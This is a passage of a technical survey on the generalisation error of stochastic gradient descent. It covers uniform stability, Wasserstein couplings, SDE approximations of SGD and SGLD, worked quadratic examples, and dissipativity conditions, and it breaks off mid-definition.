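# Wasserstein contraction of SGD modelled as a stochastic differential equation, and the generalisation bounds it gives

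## Generalisation error, stability and the distance between trained models

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method for training machine-learning models. A model has a vector θ of d adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a loss function f(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on an example z. At each step the algorithm picks one training example at random, or a small batch of them, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

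θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇f(θₜ, z)

The number η is the learning rate. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but its purpose is a low loss on new ones. Generalisation theory studies the difference between these two losses.

One branch of that theory models SGD as a continuous random motion through parameter space, governed by a stochastic differential equation. Under suitable conditions, if two copies of this motion start in different places, their probability distributions approach each other exponentially fast, a property called contraction. If the two copies also train on slightly different data, contraction keeps their distributions close throughout training, which limits the gap between training and test loss. The step from close distributions to a limit on this gap is the oldest and easiest part of the argument, and it needs only a few definitions.

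### Risk and stability

Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a dataset of n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The empirical risk F_S(θ) is the average loss over S, and the population risk F(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation error of a training algorithm A is F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)), where A(S) is the parameters the algorithm returns. If θ is fixed before S is drawn, F(θ) − F_S(θ) has mean zero over draws of S, but this no longer holds after training because θ is chosen to fit S.

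A small generalisation error does not by itself show that an algorithm has learned anything, because an algorithm that ignores its data has an expected generalisation error of exactly zero. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, use the standard split, in which the trained model's expected population risk minus the best achievable risk equals the expected generalisation error plus an optimisation error. The optimisation error measures how well the algorithm minimised the training loss. Stability theory deals only with the generalisation error.

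Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proposed to control it by asking how far the output of an algorithm moves when one training example changes. Their definition covered deterministic algorithms and the removal of one example; replacing an example costs at most twice as much. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted the idea to randomised algorithms such as SGD. Call two datasets S and S′ neighbouring if they have n examples each and differ in exactly one. The algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every neighbouring pair and every example z,

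E[f(A(S), z) − f(A(S′), z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own randomness. The condition is worst-case over data and average-case over the random choices made in training.

Uniform stability with constant ε implies that the expected generalisation error is at most ε in absolute value. The proof is a swap. Draw S and, independently, n fresh examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ. Write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the dataset S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. Since z′ᵢ played no part in training on S, the expected population risk is

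E F(A(S)) = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S), z′ᵢ).

The expected empirical risk is (1/n) Σ E f(A(S), zᵢ). But zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, so exchanging their names changes no expectation, and

E F_S(A(S)) = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′ᵢ).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a sum in which each term compares the models trained on S and on the neighbouring dataset S⁽ⁱ⁾ at a single example z′ᵢ. Uniform stability therefore bounds each term between −ε and ε. Every step before this bound is an equality, so the expected generalisation error is exactly an average sensitivity to swapping one example. Uniform stability loses precision only by replacing that average with the worst case.

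The theorem concerns an expectation, and a signed one. A generalisation error of +0.3 on half of all datasets and −0.3 on the other half would satisfy it with ε = 0. For a single dataset one needs more. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that for a deterministic algorithm with stability ε in their sense, and a loss between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ

F(A(S)) ≤ F_S(A(S)) + 2ε + (4nε + B)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

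The added terms shrink like 1/√n when ε shrinks like 1/n, but if ε shrinks only like 1/√n, the term 4nε/√(2n) does not shrink and the bound is vacuous. Feldman and Vondrák brought the dependence on ε close to the optimal rate in 2019. Papers on contraction mostly state their results in expectation.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

The definition of stability compares expectations, so it depends only on the two laws (probability distributions) of A(S) and A(S′), and not on how the random choices in one run relate to those in the other. That leaves a freedom which the whole contraction argument exploits. A coupling of two laws μ and ν is a joint construction of a pair (X, Y) in which X has law μ and Y has law ν; how X and Y depend on each other is up to the analyst. The Wasserstein distance W_p takes the best coupling available:

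W_p(μ, ν) = (inf E‖X − Y‖^p)^(1/p), for p ≥ 1.

Suppose μ puts probability ½ on each of the points 0 and 3, and ν puts ½ on each of 1 and 4. Pairing 0 with 1 and 3 with 4 always gives a distance of 1. Drawing X from μ and Y from ν independently gives a mean distance of 2, and pairing 0 with 4 and 3 with 1 gives a mean of 3. The means of μ and ν differ by 1, so no coupling has a mean distance below 1, and therefore W₁(μ, ν) = 1.

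The exponent p matters when two distributions differ by a rare but large displacement. Let μ put all its mass at 0, and let ν put mass 1 − 1/n at 0 and mass 1/n at a point a large distance D away. The only coupling of μ and ν gives W₁ = D/n and W₂ = D/√n. Training on neighbouring datasets produces something similar if the one changed example occasionally sends the parameters far away, and a bound through W₂ is then larger than one through W₁ by a factor of √n.

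W₁ also has a dual form, which Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, take as their starting point:

W₁(μ, ν) = sup |E h(X) − E h(Y)|,

with the supremum over all functions h that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that h(x) and h(y) never differ by more than ‖x − y‖. In the example on the line, the function h(x) = x attains the supremum.

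Now suppose the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters: |f(θ, z) − f(θ′, z)| ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖ for every z. Under any coupling of the two trained models, their expected losses on z differ by at most L times their mean distance. Choosing the best coupling gives

|expected generalisation error| ≤ ε ≤ L · sup W₁(law of A(S), law of A(S′)),

with the supremum over neighbouring datasets. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, rest their analysis on this inequality, and so do Zhu and colleagues. The dual form also shows that nobody can improve it by using the Lipschitz property alone, since for any two laws some L-Lipschitz functions have expectations that differ by L·W₁, or come as close to that as one likes.

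Because the definition above keeps the absolute value outside the expectation, we can choose how the two runs share their randomness without changing the stability. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the absolute value inside, so there the stability does depend on that choice.

### Why the loss in the bound is often not the training loss

The inequality needs a Lipschitz loss, but contraction needs a training loss whose gradient grows with distance from the origin, so that it pulls distant parameters back. A loss with an unbounded gradient is not Lipschitz on the whole space. The usual solution is to train on one loss and evaluate on a second, Lipschitz loss, called the surrogate.

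One of the two examples Zhu and colleagues give is to truncate the loss at a constant C and evaluate min(f, C). The truncated loss is Lipschitz if f is non-negative and has an M-Lipschitz gradient ("M-smooth"), because f then satisfies ‖∇f‖² ≤ 2Mf, an inequality that Lei and colleagues use heavily. Wherever f is below C, its gradient is at most √(2MC), and above C the truncated loss is flat, so its Lipschitz constant is √(2MC). Because the truncated loss can be lower than the original, a small truncated risk does not rule out rare, very large losses.

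The other example is more natural. The loss is Lipschitz, and the model is trained with weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the objective, but evaluated without it. Farghly and Rebeschini treat this case first. Zhu and colleagues bound the expected size of the penalty as a further error term for results about the penalised loss. This term is unnecessary for the generalisation error, because the penalty does not depend on the example and so cancels in the difference between the population risk and the empirical risk.

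Classification needs a surrogate loss for a different reason. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that under the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the uniform stability of a deterministic classifier can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data. They replace the jump with a ramp that falls linearly from 1 at the decision boundary to 0 at a margin r on the correct side. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on its population risk also bounds the error rate. It is 1/r-Lipschitz in the model's output, but this alone does not make it Lipschitz in the parameters.

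One can also drop the Lipschitz assumption. Lei and colleagues work with on-average model stability, a notion due to Lei and Ying (2020), which measures Δ², the mean squared distance between A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) averaged over the data and over i. For a non-negative M-smooth loss, their inequality has a free parameter, and optimising it gives an expected generalisation error of at most

MΔ²/2 + Δ√(2M · E F_S(A(S))).

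The second term is zero when the training loss is zero, which is useful for models that fit their data perfectly. However, the bound uses a squared distance instead of a plain one, so it is sensitive to rare large deviations, as the W₂ example showed.

### How fast two runs of SGD drift apart

Hardt and colleagues bounded the distance for SGD directly. They run the algorithm on S and on S′ from the same starting point and let both runs pick the same index at every step, which is a coupling. Let δₜ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps. With probability 1 − 1/n the chosen example is common to both datasets. Both runs then apply the same map θ ↦ θ − η∇f(θ, z), which multiplies their distance by at most some factor q. With probability 1/n the runs see different examples, and since each gradient has length at most L, this adds at most 2ηL. Hence

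E δₜ₊₁ ≤ q E δₜ + 2ηL/n, with δ₀ = 0.

The result now depends on q. Smoothness alone gives q = 1 + ηM, because the two gradients can differ by M times the distance between the models, in a direction that pushes the models further apart. If the loss is also convex and η ≤ 2/M, then q = 1. If it is γ-strongly convex (still convex after one subtracts (γ/2)‖θ‖²) and η ≤ 1/M, then q = 1 − ηγ. For this last case, Hardt and colleagues state a lemma with a weaker factor than the one their proof later uses. The stronger factor is correct for twice-differentiable losses, because the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix H lie between γ and M, so those of I − ηH lie between 0 and 1 − ηγ.

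In the strongly convex case old differences fade while new ones arrive, and the sum is a geometric series with limit 2L/(γn). In the convex case nothing fades, so the contributions pile up in proportion to the number of steps T. In the non-convex case each step multiplies what earlier steps left behind, and with a constant learning rate

E δ_T ≤ (2L/(Mn)) · ((1 + ηM)^T − 1).

With ηM = 0.01, ten thousand steps multiply an early difference by about 10⁴³. To get a usable result, Hardt and colleagues let the learning rate decay like c/t. They also used the fact that the two runs are identical until SGD first picks the changed example, which usually takes on the order of n steps, and by then the learning rate is small.

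| Training loss | Learning rate | Upper bound on ε | Lower bound on the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-strongly convex | constant, at most 1/M | 2L²/(γn) | 1/(16γn) |
| Convex | ηₜ at most 2/M | (2L²/n) Σηₜ | (L/(2n)) Σηₜ |
| Non-convex, values in [0, 1] | ηₜ at most c/t | order T^(Mc/(Mc+1))/n | order T^a/n^(1+a), a close to Mc |
| Non-convex | constant | order (1 + ηM)^T/n | exp(aT/2)/n² |

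The first three upper bounds are theorems of Hardt and colleagues. For the strongly convex bound, they project the parameters back onto a ball after every step and take L as the largest gradient on that ball, because a strongly convex loss has unbounded gradients. The lower bounds come from Zhang and colleagues, who built smooth losses and neighbouring datasets on which two SGD runs drift apart this fast. For decaying steps in the non-convex case, they also found the 2015 bound too large over a wide range of T, and proved a new upper bound that matches their lower bound up to constants and, when SGD samples with replacement, a factor of log n. With a = 0.1, 50,000 examples and 100 passes through the data, the factor multiplying 1/n falls from about 4.1 to about 1.6, ignoring constants.

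Stability also depends on whether the loss is smooth. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) gives tight stability bounds for convex losses with kinks, where an update can increase the distance between two runs despite convexity. Zhu and colleagues take its lower bounds to mean that no time-independent bound can hold for non-smooth losses in general, where time-independent means staying below a fixed value however many steps training takes.

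A decaying learning rate is a limited remedy. In every non-convex case, the bound on the distance grows like the exponential of M times the elapsed time, which is the sum of the learning rates. Steps of size c/t turn this exponential into a power of T only because they keep the elapsed time down to about c ln T. Few people train networks that way. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on a standard benchmark with steps of order 1/t and of order 1/√t, and the larger steps gave faster training and higher accuracy. They also proved a stability bound for the larger steps. It applies to networks whose output scales as a power H of the weights, where only the direction of the weight vector affects the predicted label. In these networks, a step of size η acts on the direction like a step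 of size η‖θ‖^(H−2). The bound allows steps of order 1/√t when H = 3, where the effective size is η‖θ‖. The weights shrink during training, so the effective step can again be of order 1/t, although the bound still grows with T.

### When can the growth stop?

The construction behind the lower bounds is simple enough to solve by hand in one dimension. Let f(θ, z) = ½hθ² − zθ, with a curvature h of either sign, and let S and S′ differ by having z in one and z′ in the other. After T steps the mean difference between the two runs is

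((z − z′)/(hn)) · (1 − (1 − ηh)^T).

For h > 0 this levels off as T grows. As h approaches 0 it becomes ηT(z − z′)/n, and for h < 0 it grows exponentially in T. A better coupling would not prevent this growth, because W₁ is at least the distance between the means. Adding random noise to each step would not prevent it either, because the noise leaves the means unchanged.

But a loss with h < 0 falls without limit, so both runs diverge. The exponential lower bound in the table depends on this kind of loss, because a loss that stays between 0 and 1 can't have a stability constant above 1. So one requirement is that the training loss should confine the parameters. Strong weight decay does this, and Hardt and colleagues showed that it also changes the factor q from 1 + ηM to 1 + η(M − λ), which drops below 1 once λ exceeds M. But the penalty then outweighs all the negative curvature and makes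 the objective strongly convex, so this doesn't solve the non-convex problem.

Confinement with a weaker penalty does not by itself keep the trained models close. Suppose every example is +1 or −1, with n odd, and the training loss is (θ² − 1)²/4 − z̄θ, where z̄ is the average of the examples. The loss has two local minima, near −1 and +1. If the positive examples outnumber the negative by one, full gradient descent with small steps from θ = 0 converges to the minimum near +1. Changing one positive example to −1 makes it converge to the other minimum. The two trained models are then about 2 apart, however large n is.

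The outcome is different if noise carries the parameters back and forth between the valleys. Each run then spends a share of its time in each valley, and for a fixed noise level the flipped example shifts those shares only by an amount of order 1/n. Any two individual runs may still sit in different valleys at a given moment, but their laws are close, and stability depends only on the laws. The remaining question is which losses and which kinds of noise make the laws contract, and how fast.

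Continuous time makes that easier to study. Brownian motion is the standard model of a continuous random path: over any stretch of time of length s, each coordinate moves by a Gaussian amount with mean 0 and variance s, independently of everything before. A stochastic differential equation combines it with a deterministic push,

dθₜ = b(θₜ) dt + σ dBₜ,

where Bₜ is the Brownian motion, b the drift and σ the strength of the noise. One can read the equation as a recipe for short steps. Over a short time s the parameters move by b(θ)s, plus a Gaussian kick of standard deviation σ√s in each coordinate. For small s the kick is much larger than the push, but kicks partly cancel over time while pushes in a steady direction add up. If b is minus the gradient of the training loss, the equation describes gradient descent under constant random shaking. Farghly and Rebeschini used an equation of this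 type to prove time-independent bounds for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step. Plain SGD has no such added noise. Its randomness comes entirely from the choice of examples, and replacing that by a Brownian term is an approximation.

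## How SGD is turned into a stochastic differential equation

To replace the random choice of examples by a Brownian term, one first has to isolate it. At each step SGD draws a minibatch I of k training examples and averages their loss gradients. The average g_I(θ) equals the full gradient plus an error,

g_I(θ) = ∇F_S(θ) + ζ_I(θ),

and if every example is equally likely to enter the minibatch, the error has mean zero at any fixed θ. Its covariance matrix Σ(θ) describes how large the error is in each direction. For k = 1 this matrix is the average over the training set of vᵢvᵢᵀ, where vᵢ = ∇f(θ, zᵢ) − ∇F_S(θ). Call it Σ₁(θ). If the algorithm draws k examples with replacement, Σ = Σ₁/k. Drawing without replacement multiplies this by (n − k)/(n − 1), which is zero when k = n and the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent.

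One step of SGD therefore moves the parameters by −η∇F_S(θ) plus a random kick with mean zero and covariance η²Σ(θ). A short stretch of a stochastic differential equation has the same form, with a push and a kick covariance that are both proportional to the elapsed time. Let each step take time η. The means agree if the drift is −∇F_S, and the covariances agree if the noise adds a covariance of ηΣ per unit time. With X for the parameters in continuous time, the equation is

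dX = −∇F_S(X) dt + √(ηΣ(X)) dB,

where the root is a matrix square root and step t of SGD corresponds to time ηt. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, derive it this way. The learning rate stays in the noise term because a unit of time contains 1/η steps, each of which adds a covariance of η²Σ. Since Σ = Σ₁/k when sampling is with replacement, the noise depends on the learning rate and the minibatch size only through η/k.

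The drift and the noise both depend on the dataset. Replacing one example changes the drift by 1/n times the difference of two gradients, but the noise can be more sensitive. Suppose that in one dimension all n examples have the same gradient g at some θ, so that Σ₁ = 0 there. Replacing one of them with an example whose gradient is g′ changes Σ₁ to (g′ − g)²(n − 1)/n², and its square root rises from 0 to about |g′ − g|/√n. Where Σ₁ is bounded away from zero, the change in the square root is of order 1/n.

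Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that Σ₁ has rank at most n − 1, so a model with more parameters than examples always has directions without noise. If the model fits every example perfectly, the gradients are usually all zero, so Σ₁ is also zero and the noise that contraction relies on disappears. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) requires a good model of SGD to reproduce this degenerate noise as well as agree with SGD for small steps.

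### The equations for SGLD and label noise

The generalisation proofs mostly concern other algorithms, whose noise is easier to handle. SGLD adds a Gaussian kick of variance 2η/β per coordinate to each SGD step. Farghly and Rebeschini model it by

dX = −g_I(X) dt + √(2/β) dB,

where the minibatch I stays fixed for a time η and the algorithm then draws a new one. Here nobody has replaced the minibatch error by Brownian motion. It is still in the drift, and the Brownian term stands for noise that the algorithm really adds. That noise has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and it does not depend on the data. The price is a drift that jumps every η units of time. Between jumps, the future of X depends on the current minibatch as well as on X, so X is a Markov process only when one looks at it at multiples of η.

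Plain SGD differs from SGLD, and the difference grows as the learning rate shrinks. With η = 10⁻⁴ and β = 2, the noise that SGLD adds has a standard deviation of 10⁻² per coordinate, while a minibatch error of unit variance contributes only 10⁻⁴. As η goes to 0 with the training time fixed, SGLD approaches a diffusion that still has noise, while SGD approaches gradient descent without noise. Setting β = 2/(ησ²) makes the two equations coincide on average if Σ is σ² times the identity, but Σ is rarely close to that form. This choice also makes β large (200 for η = 0.01 and σ² = 1), and the theory's constants can grow exponentially with β.

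Label-noise SGD lies between the two. Take the squared loss ½(ŷ(θ, x) − y)², where ŷ(θ, x) is the model's prediction, and let the algorithm add a fresh random error of variance δ² to the label y each time it uses an example. The full gradient is unchanged on average. The noise covariance gains a term (δ²/k)G(θ), where G is the average of ∇ŷ∇ŷᵀ over the training inputs, and the equation becomes

dX = −∇F_S(X) dt + √(η(Σ(X) + (δ²/k)G(X))) dB.

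As with plain SGD, the noise is of order √η and depends on the data, but it no longer disappears when the model fits every label. For a model with a single output, G has rank at most n, so this noise too is zero in some directions when there are more parameters than examples.

### Weak approximation

SGD draws minibatches and the equation uses Brownian motion, so there is no natural way to compare their paths one by one. Li, Tai and E compare distributions instead. Fix a training time T. The equation is a weak approximation of order α if, for every test function φ in a class of smooth functions of at most polynomial growth, there is a constant C independent of η such that

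|E φ(θₜ) − E φ(X(ηt))| ≤ Cη^α for every step t ≤ T/η.

The class contains all polynomials, so all moments of the two processes are close. The 2017 published version of *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (2015) contained the first rigorous result of this kind, for finite datasets and under strong smoothness conditions. The 2018 paper relaxed these conditions and covered more algorithms, including any update of the form θ + ηh(θ, γ, η) with independent random draws γ. This form includes SGD with label noise. For plain SGD, the 2018 paper gives an approximation of order 1. The main condition is that each example's gradient is Lipschitz in θ. The training loss must also have three derivatives, in a generalised sense, that grow at most polynomially. If it has one more such derivative, replacing F_S in the drift by F_S + (η/4)‖∇F_S‖² raises the order to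 2.

The proof compares SGD with the stochastic differential equation one step at a time and adds up the differences. In one step, SGD moves by exactly −η∇F_S(θ) on average. The equation's drift changes as θ moves, so its mean move over the same time differs from that of SGD by about (η²/2)∇²F_S(θ)∇F_S(θ). An error of order η² in each of T/η steps adds up to order η. The extra drift term in the second-order equation cancels the η² error in each step.

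Order 1 accuracy does little to justify a particular choice of noise in the equation. The noise in each step has a covariance of order η², so omitting it adds an error of only order η² per step. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, observes that gradient flow, the same equation without noise, is therefore also an approximation of order 1, as is the equation with almost any other smooth noise matrix in place of Σ. This is awkward for a contraction argument that depends on the noise. To compare these equations, Perko computed the coefficient of η in the error for linear regression with a fresh example at every step. The equations with noise were usually more accurate than gradient flow, but the ranking depended on the minibatch size and on how heavy the tails of the input features were. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) similarly warns that some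 equations derived for an optimiser are more realistic than others.

When SGD is modelled as a stochastic differential equation, most of the error for small η comes from treating separate steps as continuous motion, and less comes from replacing the minibatch noise with Gaussian noise. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (Cerrai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares SGD with the step-by-step simulation of the equation, which is full gradient descent with Gaussian noise of covariance η²Σ. These two agree to order η², but the simulation is only within order η of the equation.

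The theorem also does not directly give the W₁ bound that stability requires. Its constant C depends on the test function, while W₁ takes a supremum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, including functions with kinks. Even if the theorem did bound W₁, the bound would be of order η, and a stability proof would have to compare this discretisation error with an effect of order 1/n.

### Why a fixed horizon is not enough

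The constant C also depends on T, and Li, Tai and E do not estimate this dependence. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (Li and Wang, 2022) finds that for general losses the approximation is valid up to a time of order log(1/η). If the factor multiplying log(1/η) is 1, this time corresponds to about 460 steps at η = 0.01 and 6,900 steps at η = 0.001.

The equation can contract when the algorithm does not, so better estimates of C would not remove the difficulty. This happens with the two-valley loss (θ² − 1)²/4 − zθ when half of the examples have z = 0.3 and half have z = −0.3. The loss on each example still has a minimum in each valley. In the left valley, the minimum is near −0.79 for z = 0.3 and near −1.13 for z = −0.3. If a run starts between these two points, uses one example per step and has η below 0.35, every step moves the parameter towards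 one of them without overshooting, so the run stays between them. By symmetry, a run that starts in the mirror-image interval on the right stays there too. The two runs therefore remain more than 1.5 apart however long training lasts.

The equation for the same algorithm is dX = −(X³ − X) dt + 0.3√η dB. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so X eventually crosses between the valleys in either direction, after a time of order exp(5.6/η), and the laws of the two copies converge. At η = 0.1 the crossing time is about 10²⁴. Barbieri and colleagues prove a general upper bound of this exponential form on the mean time the solution takes to leave a bounded region, provided there is noise in at least one direction. For SGD in this example, this time is infinite. Yet over any fixed time horizon, SGD and the solution of the equation agree to order η if we change the loss far from the origin to make its gradient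 Lipschitz.

Two runs on neighbouring datasets of this kind that start at the same point of the left interval stay close, because both remain in the same valley, where the loss is strongly convex. The example therefore does not show that SGD is unstable, but this stability does not come from noise carrying the parameters between valleys. With the examples at ±1 instead of ±0.3, single-example SGD can cross between valleys, because the noise in a step can then exceed the largest opposing gradient, which is about 0.38.

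### Results that hold for all times

The approximation can hold at all times only if old errors fade, and strong convexity makes them fade. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) gave the first error bounds that hold at all times, for losses that are locally strongly convex. It approximates SGD by a truncated power series in η derived from the equation. Li and Wang point out that this leaves open whether the equation itself stays close to SGD.

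Li and Wang closed that gap in 2022 for a strongly convex training loss. They prove a weak approximation of order 2 that holds at every step, for starting points in a bounded region and small enough η. The losses on individual examples may be non-convex, as long as each rises steeply enough far from the origin that a gradient step there leads back inwards. Under these assumptions SGD never leaves a certain ball, but Gaussian noise would eventually push the equation's solution out of it. They therefore had to change the equation by smoothly reducing its noise to zero outside the ball. The theorem also applies to SGD near a single local minimum, if the run stays there, but it does not cover movement between minima.

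### A quadratic loss, worked exactly

Strong convexity still leaves the size of η as a restriction, and in one dimension we can see exactly what it does. Let the training loss be aθ²/2, with curvature a > 0, and let the gradient noise have constant variance σ². One SGD step is θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)θₜ − ηζₜ. In the long run the variance v must satisfy v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ², so

v = ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)).

The equation is dX = −aX dt + σ√η dB. Its variance decays at rate 2a and gains ησ² per unit time, which gives a long-run value of ησ²/(2a). The second-order equation has the stronger drift −a(1 + ηa/2)X and hence a smaller variance. In units of ησ²/(2a), the values are:

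| ηa | SGD | Equation | Second-order equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 or more | no finite limit | 1 | 0.5 or less |

The equation is a good approximation to SGD for ηa up to about 0.1. At ηa = 1 it gives half the true variance, and from ηa = 2 it remains stable although SGD does not. Contraction can also differ. At ηa = 2.1, the distance between two SGD runs with the same noise grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, while the distance between two solutions of the equation with the same Brownian path shrinks by a factor of about 8 over the same time.

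*On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression* (2025) starts from this failure. It shows that neither standard equation reproduces the limit on the learning rate, and that the second-order one predicts faster convergence at step sizes where SGD diverges. It proposes reversing the sign of the second-order correction, so the drift becomes −∇F_S + (η/2)∇²F_S∇F_S. On the quadratic, the corrected equation has exactly the long-run variance of SGD and is stable only for ηa < 2. But it is still only of order 1, because its mean converges too slowly on the quadratic. At ηa = 1, the mean of SGD reaches the minimum in a single step, while the mean of the corrected equation covers only 39% of the distance in that time.

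### The long-run bias of SGLD

SGLD on the same quadratic has long-run variance (2/β + ησ²)/(a(2 − ηa)), and the Langevin equation with the full gradient has long-run variance 1/(βa). With a = β = σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, these are 1.105 and 1. As η goes to 0, the difference shrinks in proportion to η and the SGLD variance tends to 1/(βa) rather than to 0, so the Langevin equation still describes the random spread of SGLD in the limit.

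Li and Wang (2022) extend this to general losses in *A sharp uniform-in-time error estimate for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. They show that the difference between the distributions of SGLD and the Langevin equation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most of order η² at all times, so the Wasserstein distance is at most of order η. They assume, among other things, that minibatch errors are bounded and that the starting distribution is already close to the target.

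Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, drop both of these but assume a γ-strongly convex and M-smooth training loss. For β = 1 and small enough η, they show that the W₂ distance between the long-run laws is at most

(12ηM√d + min(ησ₄²/2, σ₂√(2η)))/√γ,

where σ₂² and σ₄⁴ are the means of the second and fourth powers of the size of the minibatch error. So the distance is of order η if fourth moments are finite, and of order √η otherwise. The slower rate is unavoidable if one knows only the variance. To prove this, they take an error that is zero except with a small probability p, when it is ±σ/√p. Its variance is σ² for every p, but as p shrinks the errors become rare, large spikes, and at a fixed η the effect of the minibatch error on the long-run law rises to order √η. A dataset with one extreme example produces errors of roughly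 this kind, with p near 1/n if each minibatch is a single example.

The number of steps needed also depends on the minibatch size k. In *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) again assume strong convexity, and let the added noise have variance 1/n per unit time. They estimate that an accuracy of ε requires on the order of 1/ε or (n − k)/(nkε²) steps per unit time, whichever is larger. The second term comes from subsampling and dominates when k is below about 1/ε and n is much larger than k.

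### Tests on real networks

None of these theorems covers a neural network at the learning rates people use, so whether the equation describes SGD there is an empirical question. Simulating the equation directly takes too much computation, because every tiny time step needs the full gradient and the full noise covariance. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) introduces a method that needs less computation, called SVAG (stochastic variance amplified gradient). SVAG replaces each SGD step with l steps of size η/l, where l is a whole number. Each small step draws two independent minibatches and combines their gradients with weights (1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2. The weights add up to 1, so the mean gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to l, so the noise covariance grows by a factor of l. Over l small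 steps the total noise covariance is then η²Σ, as in one ordinary step. With l = 1 the method is plain SGD, and as l grows it converges to the equation at the original η, with an error of order 1/l on a fixed horizon. If the training curves hardly change as l increases, the equation tracks SGD.

They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, for 300 epochs (passes through the data). With minibatches of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.8, the validation accuracy for values of l up to 32 closely followed that of SGD. With minibatches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 6.4, the curves converged to a limit that differed from SGD's curve. Both settings have the same ratio η/k and therefore the same equation, which can't describe both if SGD behaves differently in them.

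Another experiment tested the Gaussian assumption by itself. SGD with minibatches of 125 reached 89.4% test accuracy, full gradient descent with Gaussian noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%, and full gradient descent without noise reached 75.5%. This fits the analysis of small steps, in which the approximation error comes mainly from the finite step size and the shape of the noise matters much less.

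Li, Malladi and Arora also derived a sign, measurable during training, that the equation approximates SGD poorly. It applies to networks trained with weight decay that have normalisation layers, so that multiplying the weights by a positive constant does not change the loss. Suppose SGD and the equation each reach equilibrium. If the total noise variance in SGD's equilibrium is smaller than the mean squared norm of the full gradient, the two equilibria differ by more than a factor of √2 in at least one of three quantities: the squared weight norm, the squared gradient norm and the noise variance. Large minibatches reduce the noise and so make this condition more likely to hold. In the quadratic example, the ratio of noise variance to mean squared gradient is (2 − ηa)/(ηa), which is below 1 exactly when ηa exceeds 1.

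I think the positive result is good evidence about accuracy but weak evidence about stability. The experiments compare average behaviour to within a fraction of a percentage point. Uniform stability concerns the effect of a single training example, which on CIFAR-10 would be of order 1/50,000, or 0.002%. The runs were also finite, so they can't show whether the long-run distributions agree.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) later adapted the SVAG test to methods that rescale each coordinate of the gradient, such as Adam, and supported the resulting equations with experiments on vision and language models. For these methods, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the minibatch size, whereas in the equation for SGD it grows in proportion to the minibatch size.

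All of this assumes that each minibatch is drawn independently of earlier ones. Training usually shuffles the dataset and goes through it once per epoch, so the examples already used determine which ones are left. Perko notes that the parameters alone no longer form a Markov process in this case, and that the standard theory does not apply. He proposes replacing Brownian motion with a process that repeats the same random increments in every epoch, possibly in a new order. He proves that the resulting equation converges for strongly convex losses and decaying step sizes, but no rigorous theorem yet links it to shuffled SGD.

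## Dissipativity, and which training losses have it

Contraction papers assume dissipativity, a term from dynamical systems theory, to ensure that the training loss confines the parameters. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) made it a standard assumption for SGLD. Later papers use the term for conditions of very different strength, so it matters which one a theorem assumes.

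### Three conditions under one name

Let f(θ) be the loss on one example, including any penalty. The papers impose their conditions on every example, so that they also hold for every minibatch average. Raginsky and colleagues use the one-point form, with constants m > 0 and b ≥ 0:

⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ ≥ m‖θ‖² − b for all θ.

It means that far from the origin, a gradient step always has an inward component, which grows in proportion to the distance. Zhu and colleagues use a two-point form with a slack K:

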